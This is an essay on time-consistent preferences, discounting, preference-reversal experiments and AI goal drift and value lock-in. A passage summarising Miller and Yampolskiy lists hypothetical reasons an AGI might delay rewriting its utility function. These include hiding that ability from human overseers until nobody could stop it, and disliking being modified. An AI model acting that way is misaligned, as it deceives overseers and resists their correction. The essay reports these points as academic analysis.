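# Time consistency of preferences and the long-run lock-in of values in AI systems

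## What it means for preferences to stay fixed over time

An agent's preferences are time consistent if it ranks the same dated options the same way whenever it evaluates them, so that it has no reason to abandon a plan it has made. Economists study this property because people often do abandon their plans, saving less than they meant to or putting off work they had promised themselves to do. Philosophers also ask whose values should count when a person expects to care about different things later in life. In artificial intelligence (AI), these questions bear on whether a system would keep the goals its developers gave it, and on whether AI could help one set of values remain dominant for a very long time.

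The usual theory of choice covers little of this. *Preference Change*, by Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, observes that most models of rational action assume that preferences change only when beliefs do. Starting with preferences at a single moment helps show how much that assumption takes for granted.

### Preferences, utility and the discounted sum

An agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. A preference is the agent's comparison of two options. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B holds but B ≽ A does not, the agent strictly prefers A to B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between them, written A ∼ B.

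Theorists usually add two conditions. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity requires that if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it also ranks A at least as high as C. The best-known argument for transitivity concerns a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap she likes. She starts with A and pays a dealer to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with the stamp she started with and is thirty cents poorer.

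When an agent's ranking of a finite list of options meets both conditions, a utility function can represent it by giving higher numbers to options the agent ranks higher. For a choice at one moment, only the order of the numbers matters.

Choices over time ask for more than an order, because the agent has to weigh a satisfaction on one date against a satisfaction on another. The standard model does this by addition. Let uₜ stand for the agent's satisfaction at date t, and let the agent evaluate a plan at date s. The value of the plan is then

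Vₛ = λ(0)·uₛ + λ(1)·uₛ₊₁ + λ(2)·uₛ₊₂ + …

Here λ is the discount function, which gives the weight an agent puts on rewards at different dates when it evaluates a plan. By convention, λ(0) = 1. In the most common version, each period of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor δ, where 0 < δ ≤ 1. If δ is 0.9, ten units of satisfaction two periods away count as 8.1 units today. The model thus separates the value of a good, which is the same whenever it arrives, from the discount for delay. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the model applies the same discount to all types of goods.

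In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1955) wrote the general form of this sum as an integral over continuous time. He pointed out that the satisfactions in it must be measured on a scale, not just ranked. Changing the scale's zero or unit doesn't affect which plan comes out best, but any other rescaling would.

### Three ways for preferences to hold still

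The subscript s in Vₛ marks the date at which the person evaluates the plan. Someone who draws up a plan in January may evaluate it differently in June, because nothing in the model so far guarantees that the two evaluations agree. Strotz described the plan that looks best today as only the plan the person will start to follow.

Once the date of evaluation is explicit, "fixed preferences" turns out to cover three separate properties. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, gives each a formal definition. Write (x, t) for a reward x that arrives at date t, and ∼ᵣ for indifference as judged at date r. Take two dates r and s, two rewards x and y, and two delays a and b, and consider three statements:

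- A: (x, r+a) ∼ᵣ (y, r+b). At date r, the agent is indifferent between x after delay a and y after delay b.
- B: (x, s+a) ∼ᵣ (y, s+b). Still at date r, it is indifferent between the same two rewards when both have moved by the same amount of time.
- C: (x, s+a) ∼ₛ (y, s+b). It is indifferent between those moved rewards when it judges them at date s.

For example, let r be today and s be four weeks from today. In A, a person compares $100 now with $110 in one week. In B, the person today compares $100 in four weeks with $110 in five weeks. In C, the person compares the same two payments as in B, but does so at s, when the $100 is available immediately and the $110 is a week away.

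Preferences satisfy **stationarity** if, at a single time of evaluation, delaying two dated rewards by the same amount does not change their ranking.

**Time invariance** holds when A is true if and only if C is true. The agent applies the same rule at every date, counting time from the moment it chooses.

**Time consistency** holds when B is true if and only if C is. The two statements have the same payments and dates and differ only in the moment of judgement, so a time-consistent agent that makes a plan at week zero for week four still agrees with that plan when week four comes.

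Each property must hold for every choice of dates, rewards and delays. Halevy states them for indifference to keep the notation short. If the agent also prefers more money to less and sooner to later, the properties also hold for strict preferences.

Halevy's central proposition is that any two of the three properties imply the third. The statements A, B and C make the proof very short:

1. Stationarity and time invariance give consistency: B holds if and only if A does, and A if and only if C does, so B and C stand or fall together.
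2. Stationarity and consistency give time invariance: A goes with B, and B with C, so A goes with C.
3. Time invariance and consistency give stationarity: A goes with C, and C with B, so A goes with B.

No single property implies either of the others, though. Whenever an agent's later judgement departs from its earlier one, either its ranking at a single moment was not stationary or its rule of judgement changed between the two dates. Halevy, who later measured the three properties separately in an experiment with students, observes that most of the literature had assumed time invariance without saying so. Under that assumption, stationarity and time consistency coincide, and economists came to treat them as the same property.

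Stationarity, time consistency and time invariance are different properties, as an example adapted from Strotz shows. A woman has her birthday on 26 September and wants champagne on that day more than on any other. On 1 September she prefers champagne in 25 days (the 26th) to champagne in 24 days (the 25th). If both options are delayed by one day, she prefers champagne in 25 days (the 26th) to champagne in 26 days (the 27th). The equal delay has switched her preference from the later glass to the earlier one, so her preferences are not stationary. They are still time consistent, because on the 2nd, the 10th and the 25th she still wants the champagne on the 26th. By the proposition, they therefore cannot be time invariant. On 1 September she preferred a delay of 25 days to one of 24, but on 2 September she prefers 24 to 25, because her birthday is a day nearer.

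Strotz concluded that a person can give a future pleasure more or less weight for two different reasons, its distance from the present and its calendar date. Theories that treat the present date as fixed do not need to distinguish them. Only the distance changes as the day approaches, so it is the only one of the two that can make a person disagree with her earlier plan.

In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a difficulty for the framework itself. He describes a man who likes an occasional glass of wine, but not on two consecutive days. The man had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so he wants one today. He will have one in nine days' time, so he wants none on the tenth day. His ranking is not stationary, yet he and his later self agree about the tenth day. By Halevy's definition he also fails time invariance, which Schwarz finds misleading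 because the man's attitude to wine has not changed, and only what happens the day before differs. Schwarz concludes that Halevy tacitly assumes separability, meaning that the ranking of rewards at given dates does not depend on what happens at other dates, although Halevy says he imposes no such restriction.

Both have a point. The three-line proof is valid whatever the symbols stand for, and it does not assume separability. But a pair such as (wine, day 10) fully describes an option only if what happens on neighbouring days does not affect how the agent ranks it. Otherwise the agent has to rank whole histories, including past days, and Schwarz shows that invariance and consistency then no longer imply stationarity. This matters for any creature whose habits make its enjoyment of today's wine depend on yesterday's.

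### Naive agents, sophisticated agents and precommitment

An agent with time-inconsistent preferences acts differently depending on whether it foresees that its later preferences will differ from its present ones. A naive agent does not foresee this, while a sophisticated agent does and plans accordingly. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), treat these as two extremes. In their model, the two agents have identical preferences and differ only in their expectations about their own future behavior. A person could also fall between the extremes, knowing that she will be tempted but misjudging how strongly. O'Donoghue and Rabin think real people show elements of both.

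The naive agent makes the plan that looks best, drops it when the time comes to act, makes another, and may repeat this indefinitely. Strotz saw two options for the sophisticated agent. It can give up its preferred plan and choose the best one it will actually carry out, treating its own future disobedience as a constraint, like a limited budget. Or it can precommit, which means acting now to restrict or penalise its later self's choices.

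Strotz took the motto of his paper from the story of Ulysses in the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the song of the Sirens but knows that anyone who hears it will steer towards them and come to harm. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. This meets every part of the definition, because he expects his preferences to shift and acts beforehand to stop his later self from getting what he will then want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) treats this as the extreme form of the strategy, because the ropes physically restrain him. A penalty is milder, because it discourages the unwanted choice but leaves the later self free to make it.

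A naive Ulysses would not have asked for the ropes, because he would have trusted himself to sail past. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that only a sophisticated agent has reason to want fewer options, which is why economists treat a demand for commitment as evidence that people partly know their own weakness. Most readers side with the Ulysses who orders the ropes, because the Sirens kill, but the story does not settle whether he or the Ulysses who later begs for release is right. Strotz saw nothing plainly irrational in a person having "an intertemporal tussle with himself", so long as he takes the prospect of the tussle into account.

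### Four changes under one name

People use "preference change" for several events that have little in common beyond their result. Imagine a woman who in January would rather spend her June savings on piano lessons than on a week at the beach, and who in June books the beach. A slightly fuller version of the discounted sum shows where the change could have come in:

Vₛ = the sum over all dates t of λ(t − s) · Eₛ[u(cₜ, hₜ)]

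Eₛ is the probability-weighted average over the outcomes that the agent considers possible at date s, cₜ is what the agent consumes at date t, and hₜ is a record of what it consumed before date t.

*Altered weights on dates.* The benefits of lessons come slowly, while those of a beach come at once. In January both were months away, so the difference in timing hardly mattered. By June the beach is near. Her discount function λ is the same as before, but the delay t − s has shrunk, so she now gives each date a different weight. Strotz studied this change and showed that an agent of this kind keeps to its plans only if it discounts at a constant rate. Economists' ordinary usage is close to this. Shefrin (2025) writes that economists who speak of changing utility functions typically have in mind people who appear to change their minds over time, such as those who repeatedly put a task off until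 tomorrow.

Experience can change her tastes. If she spent Easter by the sea and came to like it, the record hₜ has changed, and so has the pleasure she would take in another week there, but the function u that turns experience into satisfaction has stayed the same. Ryder and Heal's habit model, in which satisfaction depends on a weighted average of past consumption, is an example. This kind of change need not make her abandon a plan. If she had known in January how the Easter trip would affect her, she could have ranked whole years in advance, including the trip, and kept to that ranking.

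Her basic values may also have changed, so that she no longer thinks mastering an instrument is worthwhile. Her utility function u is then different, and her January and June functions rank even complete histories differently, with every fact settled. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Blandine, who for years placed enormous value on emotion and wanted to play in a band, but has completely lost that wish and now intends to study particle physics. She receives an invitation to join a band and a university offer on the same day. Values can change through a decision, through outside events such as a diagnosis or a shift in the surrounding culture, or as a character develops. Pettigrew argues that in each case, telling someone to choose by their values no longer settles what they should do, because it doesn't specify which values to use.

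Finally, she may have heard that the piano teacher is no good, in which case only her beliefs, Eₛ, have changed. Had someone asked her in January, she would have said that she would go to the beach if the teacher were bad. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built his model of preference change on the idea that, after learning a fact, an agent has the preferences it already had on the supposition of that fact. This explanation does not cover Strotz's question, which is whether people would break their plans even if everything turned out as they had expected.

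All four stories end with the same booking, so the booking does not show which of them is true. Halevy says that his own relations only rationalise choices, which many different mental processes could have produced. Some economists have therefore tried to reduce the number of possible explanations. Stigler and Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changes in prices and incomes, can explain addiction, habits, fashions and the effects of marketing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, economists largely dropped the subject of preference change as a result. The entry expresses doubt that so much can be explained with so little, because the formal models that trace changed preferences to changed information work only under fairly strong constraints. Jeffrey's model, for example, requires that the agent's valuation of complete possible worlds never changes, whereas Blandine's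 valuation did change.

### Goal drift and value lock-in

In discussions of AI, goal drift is an unplanned movement of an agent's behaviour away from the goal it was given. The term describes behaviour, so identifying drift does not show which of the four changes caused it, or whether the agent simply made mistakes. An agent that learns something new and switches methods to pursue the same goal has not drifted.

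Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values keeps control for a very long time and is very hard to change. The term fits a society, or the whole world, better than it fits one mind, because a set of values could keep control through laws or machines after the people who first held them had died or changed their minds. Arguments that AI could bring about such a state often rely on an artificial agent whose preferences stay the same unless someone alters them, and which could therefore protect the same values for centuries. If the agent's preferences can change in any of the four ways above, its long life is not enough to preserve the values, and anyone making the argument has to explain what else would keep them from changing.

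## Discounting and the reversal of plans

The shape of an agent's discount function determines whether the agent drops a plan merely because its date is near. In an example from *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019), an agent gives a reward t days away the weight 1/(1+t). On Monday it knows that on Tuesday it must choose between a payment of 16 that day and a payment of 30 on Wednesday.

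On Monday, the 16 is one day away and is worth 16 × 1/2 = 8, while the 30 is two days away and is worth 30 × 1/3 = 10. The agent therefore wants its Tuesday self to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, the 16 is available immediately and counts in full, while the 30 is one day away and is worth 30 × 1/2 = 15, so the agent takes the 16.

The payments, their dates and the formula are the same on both days. The agent prefers to wait if the ratio of Wednesday's weight to Tuesday's is more than 16/30, or about 0.53. On Monday the ratio is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or two thirds, so the agent plans to wait. On Tuesday it is one half, so the agent takes the 16. With the standard weights δᵗ, the ratio would be δ on both days, and the agent would keep to its plan, which would be to wait if δ = 0.6 and to take the 16 if δ = 0.5.

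The weights 1/(1+t) are the simplest case of hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t periods away has the weight 1/(1+κt) and a larger κ means more impatience. A hyperbolic discounter strongly dislikes a one-day delay to a reward due today but hardly minds the same delay to a reward due in a hundred days. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that such an agent is rational in the economists' sense, since on each day it has complete and transitive preferences and picks the option it likes best. Its preferences on Monday and Tuesday differ, as two people's might.

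### Which weights keep a plan intact

Strotz showed that an agent whose discount function depends only on the delay keeps to its plans only if it discounts at a constant rate. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) let the discount weights depend on the agent's age as well, partly because people seem to become less short-sighted as they grow older.

Let λₛ(t) be the weight that an agent at date s gives to a reward at date t. The agent has one list of weights for date 1, another for date 2, and so on, and the lists need not resemble each other. Lattimore and Hutter call the agent time consistent if, in every possible environment and after every possible history, its later weights pick out the same actions as its earlier ones did. Their theorem is that this holds exactly when, for each date s, there is a number αₛ such that

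λₛ(t) = αₛ · λ₁(t) for every date t from s onwards.

In other words, each later list must be the first list multiplied by a constant, with the dates that have already passed struck off.

One half of the proof is immediate. If an agent multiplies all its weights by the same positive number, the value of every plan is multiplied by that number too, so the best plan stays the best.

For the other half, suppose that the agent is consistent, and offer it a choice between one reward at date 5 and another at date 6. Choose the sizes of the rewards so that, by its date-1 weights, the agent is exactly indifferent. If the date-1 weights are 0.5 and 0.25, rewards of 0.4 and 0.8 will do. Now suppose that at date 4 the agent's weights on those two dates stand in some other ratio than two to one. It would then strictly prefer one of the rewards, say the earlier. Add a very small amount to the later reward.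 By its date-1 weights the agent now prefers the later reward, but at date 4 it still prefers the earlier one, so it reverses its plan, which contradicts the assumption. The ratio must therefore be the same at both dates of evaluation. The same argument applies to dates 6 and 7, and because the two pairs share date 6, one constant has to serve for all of them. (A date with zero weight must keep zero weight.)

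Strotz's result follows in two lines. Lattimore and Hutter call a rule "sliding" if the weight depends only on the delay, so that the agent at date 2 sees date t+1 just as the agent at date 1 saw date t:

1. Because the rule slides, λ₂(t+1) = λ₁(t).
2. Because the agent is consistent, λ₂(t+1) = α · λ₁(t+1).

Hence λ₁(t+1) = λ₁(t)/α for every t. Each further step of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor 1/α, the δ of the standard model. Economists call these weights geometric, or exponential when time is continuous. Because a sliding rule is time invariant and geometric weights are stationary, this result is the last of the three implications in Halevy's proposition, for the case of discounted sums.

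### An agent that postpones for ever

Taking 16 instead of 30 is a modest loss. Lattimore and Hutter construct a much worse case, in which an agent gives equal weight to rewards at the present step and the next one, and no weight to later rewards. At each step, the agent can either collect a reward and stop, or move on to the next step. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on.

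At step 1 the agent compares a reward of 1/2 now with a reward of 2/3 at the next step. It discounts neither, so it moves on, intending to collect the 2/3. At step 2 it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 at the next step and moves on again. It does this at every step and never collects anything.

A geometric discounter eventually stops postponing and collects its reward. With δ = 0.9, the rewards at the first four steps are worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and about 0.583 from the standpoint of step 1, so the agent plans to collect at step 3 and does so. A short horizon alone does not cause the postponement either. An agent that counted every step up to step 10 in full and ignored everything after it would wait until step 10 and collect 10/11. The postponing agent keeps waiting because its horizon moves forward with each step instead of staying at a fixed date.

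Programs with a retreating horizon are common. Lattimore and Hutter mention game-playing programs, which often search a fixed number of moves ahead from the current position. In practice these programs seldom postpone in this way, and they suggest this is because few strategic games have rewards arranged like those in the example. The theorem concerns every possible environment, and an agent with inconsistent weights may well be in one where it never has reason to change its plans.

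Rounding errors alone will make a computer's weights slightly inconsistent, so it matters how much harm a small departure can do. Lattimore and Hutter measure the harm as regret: the value of the best plan minus the value of what the agent will actually do, both judged by its weights at date 1. They measure the distance D(j, k) between the weights at dates j and k by adding up the absolute differences over all the dates still to come at the later of the two. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

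regret ≤ ε + D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(t−1, t),

where t is the date after which the rest of the best plan is worth no more than some small ε. If the weights barely move, the agent loses very little. The same reasoning covers an agent that applies consistent weights but cuts them off after some large number of steps.

However, the distances add up over successive steps. Lattimore and Hutter also construct a case in which the weights shift by the same small amount at each step and the regret grows with the number of steps, coming close to the bound. The bound therefore guarantees low regret only if the weights change little in total over the agent's whole planning period. It places no useful limit on the postponing agent's regret, because that agent's weights change by a total of 1 from each step to the next, which equals the largest possible reward.

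### Successive selves as players in a game

The postponing agent is naive, whereas a sophisticated agent would see at step 1 that it was not going to collect at step 2. To work out what a sophisticated agent should do, Lattimore and Hutter treat it as a series of players, one for each step. Each player controls only the action at its own step and judges the whole outcome by that step's weights.

In their example, the agent at step 1 can take a reward of 4 and get nothing afterwards, or take 1 and choose again at step 2. At step 2 it can take either 3 immediately, or 1 immediately and 3 at step 3. At step 1 the agent weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2 it weights rewards at the two remaining steps by 3 and 1.

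By the first weights, taking the 4 is worth 8 and the sequence 1, 1, 3 is worth 9, so a naive agent plans to get the sequence. But by the weights at step 2, taking the 3 immediately is worth 9 and waiting for it is worth only 6. The agent would therefore take the 3 at step 2 and end up with the sequence 1, 3, which is worth 5 by the first weights. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would not follow through on the plan worth 9, so it takes the 4 to avoid ending up with 5.

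A plan of this kind is a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that whatever has happened before, no player gains by departing from the plan at its turn while the others keep to it. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one such plan always exists in their setting. There may be several, and the postponing agent's problem has exactly two, one in which the agent collects at odd-numbered steps and one in which it collects at even-numbered steps. A player that expects the next one to collect waits for the slightly larger reward, but a player that expects the next one to wait collects at once, because any later reward lies beyond its horizon. With foresight, the agent therefore receives 1/2 or 2/3 instead of nothing, depending on what the players expect of each other. The player at step 1 would do best to wait for the 2/3, but Lattimore and Hutter find surprisingly little work on how successive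 players would settle on one equilibrium, and they count this as another reason to choose consistent weights.

*Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (Ekeland and Lazrak, 2008) studies a government that divides output between consumption and investment, weighs the lifetimes of living and unborn generations, and cannot bind its successors. Time in the model is continuous, so no government has an immediate successor. The paper therefore assumes that each government controls a short interval, then lets the interval shrink to zero. When the government's discount rate differs from that of private individuals, the paper finds a continuum of equilibria, each leading to a different long-run stock of capital. The economy's long-run wealth then depends on what each government expects later governments to do. When the two rates are equal, only one long-run capital stock is possible.

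A sophisticated agent does not always behave like a consistent agent with different discount weights. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which its equilibrium behaviour does not match that of any agent that simply maximises a discounted sum, whatever the weights.

### Rewriting the weights

People have few ways to deal with a later self they distrust. In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, someone who expects to put off cleaning her room can clean half of it today, or promise her roommate $1,000 if it is still dirty tomorrow. An artificial agent might be able to change its own preferences instead, a possibility Miller and Yampolskiy consider for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most of what people can do. Theorists usually expect such a system to protect its utility function from change, but an agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason to alter its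 own, because its later selves are to some extent different agents with different aims.

In their proposal, the agent replaces the weight 1/(1+t) with 1/(1+t+m), where t is still the delay from the present and m is the number of periods since it made the change. If it makes the change on Monday, then on Tuesday m is 1. The 16 available that day has weight 1/2 and is worth 8, while the 30 due on Wednesday has weight 1/3 and is worth 10. These values are the same as they were on Monday, so the agent waits for the 30.

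Lattimore and Hutter's theorem explains why this works for every choice. The sum t + m is the number of days from Monday to the reward, which stays the same as time passes. The agent now weights rewards by calendar date instead of by delay, and the weight for each date never changes.

The modified agent is no longer time invariant, so its behaviour would change over time. After 99 days, a reward today has the weight 1/100 and a reward tomorrow 1/101, so the agent would turn down 16 today for anything above 16.16 tomorrow. It initially demanded twice as much for a day's wait, but has become extremely patient because it still follows the preferences it had on the first Monday. The date of the change also matters. If the agent had first been able to rewrite its weights on Tuesday, it would have fixed Tuesday's preferences and taken the 16.

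Hyperbolic weights also cause a technical problem for an agent with no end date. Lattimore and Hutter note that the weights do not add up to a finite total, so two very different plans can both have infinite value. They suggest raising the denominator to a power slightly greater than 1, which removes the problem and changes little else.

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that the Monday agent cannot be content with what its Tuesday self will do, because if it were, it would already have Tuesday's weights. This shows that the agent disapproves of the reversal, but not that it would accept any loss, however large, to prevent it. In the example, the reversal reduces the value of the outcome from 10 to 8 by Monday's weights, so the agent would not accept a remedy that lost it more than 2. Miller and Yampolskiy also list six reasons why an AGI might not change its weights, at least at first.

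An AI system may be unable to change its preferences. Its makers may have blocked changes to its utility function, perhaps because they believed the function was correct.

An AI may not want to change its utility function. The function could include a dislike of being modified, or the change could make the AI lose something else it cares about. Miller and Yampolskiy compare the AI to a person who most wants to marry someone very charitable but is also hurt when a charitable partner puts strangers first. She could choose to stop feeling hurt, but only by becoming someone who does not mind being neglected by the person she loves.

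An agent may be able to keep to its plan just by binding its later self. It could take steps now that force the later choice, or leave its later self with less intelligence, fewer resources or worse information. A later self that knows it has been weakened might follow the old plan because it trusts the earlier judgement more than its own. The method fails if there are too many possible futures for the agent to say in advance what to do in each. A weakened self may also blunder.

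A system still under human control might put off rewriting itself to hide that it can, and do it once nobody could stop it.

An AGI racing to claim distant resources might put off the repair because making it takes time. The universe is expanding, so the AGI would permanently lose some of those resources with every nanosecond of delay.

Finally, the new weights depend on m, which depends on a clock. Under relativity, clocks that move very fast or are in strong gravity run at different rates. If an AGI sent a copy of itself to another star and back, the copy would count fewer periods than the original, and the two would disagree about trade-offs. A later self bound by its elapsed time might travel fast or go near a black hole to alter the count.

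None of this rests on evidence from real systems, and the six reasons differ greatly in strength. The loss of a few nanoseconds explains only a short postponement. The problem with clocks would arise only for agents that travel very fast or near very massive bodies, and they could agree to use one particular clock. Restrictions imposed by the makers and the use of outside commitments don't require such unusual conditions, and either could leave an agent with inconsistent preferences for a long time. Miller and Yampolskiy advise programmers who can choose a utility function to choose a time-consistent one.

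### How common inconsistent discounting is

Miller and Yampolskiy also claim that almost every kind of discounting except the standard one leads to inconsistency. They infer that if an AGI's utility function emerged unpredictably from its code, it would almost certainly be inconsistent. They add that there is no rational reason to prefer the standard form, and that Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary.

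The claim is correct for sliding rules. A weight can fall with delay in infinitely many ways, but the consistent ones form a family with a single parameter, δ.

A discounting rule that attaches weights to calendar dates need not be exponential to be time consistent. Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent can be consistent with any list of weights if it uses the same list at every date. The weights can fall hyperbolically from a fixed starting date, drop to zero at a fixed date, or rise on a particular date. Miller and Yampolskiy's own remedy, 1/(1+t+m), is one of these lists.

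The inference about AGI therefore depends on how the system stores its preferences. If it measures every delay from the moment of choice, or uses new, unrelated weights at each date, an arbitrary design will almost certainly be inconsistent. If it keeps one fixed valuation of dated outcomes and uses it for every choice, the design will be consistent, however odd the valuation is. An unpredictable origin does not show which kind of system would result, and Miller and Yampolskiy give no argument that it would be the inconsistent kind.

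### Experiments on preference reversal

Most of the evidence that people discount hyperbolically comes from pairs of answers collected on one day. Many people say they would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Such answers violate stationarity, but predicting from them that people will reverse their plans requires assuming that their preferences are also time invariant. To test that assumption, an experimenter has to ask the same people again later.

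Halevy tested the three properties with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. In one list of choices, each student chose between $100 immediately and sums from $99 to $110 a week later. In another, both payments were delayed by a further four weeks. Four weeks later, the students faced the second list again, now with the $100 available immediately. The point at which a student switches to the later payment shows how much she requires to wait a week. Each property requires two of the student's three switching points to be equal.

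The students met every week in compulsory tutorials, so collecting a later payment required no extra trip. A coin toss decided whether the advance choice or the later one would count. Because a student might repeat her earlier answer to hedge against the coin toss, Halevy ran a second version with a five-week gap. In that version, only the later choices counted, and the students did not know beforehand that they would be making them. He analysed 117 students in the main experiment and 59 in the second version.

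In *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, Janssens, Kramer and Swart offered similar choices to adults in farming households in Kwara State, Nigeria, in 2012. Each participant divided ten vouchers between two dates a month apart. A voucher for the later date was always worth 200 naira, and one for the sooner date was worth between 100 and 200. Participants made one division between the next day and a month later, and another between dates two and three months away. Two months later, the interviewers returned unannounced and let them revise the second division. Participants could earn at most about three days' wages. The researchers had all three divisions for 240 people.

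| Pattern of choices | Halevy, main (117) | Halevy, second version (59) | Janssens and colleagues (240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary and consistent | 35.0% | 37.3% | 37.1% |
| Consistent but not stationary | 12.8% | 5.1% | 19.2% |
| Stationary but not consistent | 21.4% | 20.3% | 19.6% |
| Neither | 30.8% | 37.3% | 24.2% |

The figures for Halevy's students come from the $100 lists; the $10 lists gave similar patterns. The results from the two groups are strikingly similar, given how much the groups and the experimenters' questions differed. In all three columns, many people violate only one of the two properties. Someone who saw only the first day's answers would have mistaken the consistent but non-stationary participants for people who break their plans, and would have missed the stationary participants who did revise theirs.

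Miller and Yampolskiy's agent belongs in the last row. It is a textbook hyperbolic discounter, which applies the same rule on every date and becomes less patient as the sooner payment draws near. Among Halevy's students, 3 of the 117 in the main experiment and 5 of the 59 in the second version chose this way. These counts use a strict standard, under which even a one-dollar difference between two switching points is a violation. Ignoring one-dollar differences raises the share of consistent students from 48 to 60 per cent in the main experiment and from 42 to 56 per cent in the second version, but the number of hyperbolic discounters does not change. In Nigeria, very few participants reversed their choices while remaining time invariant, and only 10.4 per cent violated both stationarity and consistency in the direction of impatience.

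Halevy suggests that some of the non-stationary but consistent students at first doubted whether a later payment would really come, so their choices reflected risk rather than a taste for the present. For the students whose choices varied with the date, he points to a shortage of cash. In the main experiment, 25 students took every immediate payment in one of the lists that offered $100 at once, and only 4 of them were time invariant. Without these 25, the consistent share rises from 48 to 55 per cent. But a shortage of cash does not explain all the revisions, since 15 of the 53 remaining students whose first-day answers were stationary still revised their choices.

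Janssens and colleagues could test the explanation directly, because they had been interviewing the same households about their finances every week. They reasoned that a person who unexpectedly runs short of money and cannot borrow will want the vouchers sooner than she had planned, even if her discounting never changes. They counted participants as constrained if they could not easily raise 20,000 naira in an emergency and had lost more than 80 per cent of their wealth between the two rounds. Of these, 47 per cent violated consistency alone, in the direction of impatience, compared with 18 per cent of the other participants. For losses that people had anticipated, the differences mostly had the predicted sign but were not statistically significant.

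People with good access to credit pose the opposite problem. Miller and Yampolskiy note that anyone who can borrow and lend freely at an interest rate i will treat money as a standard discounter does, with δ = 1/(1+i). Even their hyperbolic agent, offered 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday, could choose the 30, borrow 16 against it on Tuesday and still have money left after repaying the loan on Wednesday. Choices about money may therefore reveal the interest rate a person faces or how short of cash she is, but very little about her patience.

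Some experimenters have used unpleasant work, which people cannot borrow or lend as they can money. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger reported that participants were inconsistent on average about when to do a task, but consistent about money. Halevy doubts this contrast because the participants made the advance decisions about work in a laboratory and the later ones online.

### What a change of mind can prove

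Even in a perfectly run experiment of this type, people may also change their choice because they have since learned more about how busy, hungry or tired they will be. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, ask which patterns of revision could not come from a time-consistent person who has merely received new information.

In a well-known study by Read and van Leeuwen, about half the participants chose a healthy snack over an unhealthy one a week ahead, but only about a fifth did when unexpectedly allowed to choose again on the day. Many economists regard this as a model case of preference reversal. Strack and Taubinsky show that people with entirely consistent preferences could produce the same pattern. Suppose that on the day each person has a 20 per cent chance of feeling overfed, in which case the healthy snack is better for her by 5 units.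 Otherwise the unhealthy snack is better by 1 unit. Someone who does not yet know how she will feel orders the healthy snack, because the unhealthy one is worse on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2). If 38 per cent of people are in this position and the rest already know how they will feel, about 50 per cent order the healthy snack in advance and 20 per cent choose it on the day. Everyone who switches moves towards the unhealthy snack, and does so for a reason she would have accepted beforehand.

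Strack and Taubinsky's main theorem extends this to options that lie along a line, such as shares of work to do today, when each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Choices between two options always qualify. Even if the experimenter knows how a person ranks all the options in advance and exactly how often she would hold each ranking later, the data rule out time consistency only if there are two options such that she prefers one in advance and the other every time afterwards. If there is any chance that she would keep her original preference between them, the stakes on those occasions could be high enough to justify her plan. The data cannot rule this out, because rankings show which option she prefers but not by how much. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study that has found so complete a reversal.

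Measurements of the size of the bias are just as fragile. Many researchers use a simplified version of hyperbolic discounting in which everything later than the present is multiplied by an extra factor β, so that β = 1 means no bias and a smaller β means a stronger bias towards the present. Strack and Taubinsky imagine someone who plans to do half of a task on one date and half on a later date but, when the first date arrives, does 45 per cent on average, roughly what Augenblick and colleagues observed. They then estimate β under fourteen combinations of assumptions about how the cost of effort rises and what the person learns between the two decisions. All fourteen fit the data perfectly, but the estimates run from 0.15, an extreme bias towards the present, to 8.17, an equally extreme bias towards the future.

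The people in the two lower rows of the table above revised their choices, and some may have done so because of how they discount the future. But the experimenters observed only one revision per person, and a person with consistent preferences might also revise a choice once if their circumstances changed. Strack and Taubinsky find that this ambiguity remains even when the data include people's decisions about whether to commit themselves in advance.

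A different experiment could better identify time inconsistency by using a good whose value to the person is unaffected by anything she learns between the two choices. Money in the distant future is a plausible candidate, because an unexpectedly busy Tuesday hardly changes what a payment next year is worth. The experimenter can ask people, in advance and again on the day, how much of that money they would accept for an extra hour of work, and then compare the two prices. In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, the published version of the paper, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) conclude that time inconsistency is identifiable where people can price their options in this way.

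## Tastes shaped by past consumption: the Ryder and Heal model

The agents in the last section got the same pleasure from a reward regardless of what they had received before, but few goods work that way. Crawford's *Habits Revealed* (2009) recalls that Paul Samuelson himself remarked in 1952 that the wine he drank yesterday and the wine he will drink tomorrow can affect how much milk he would give up for wine today.

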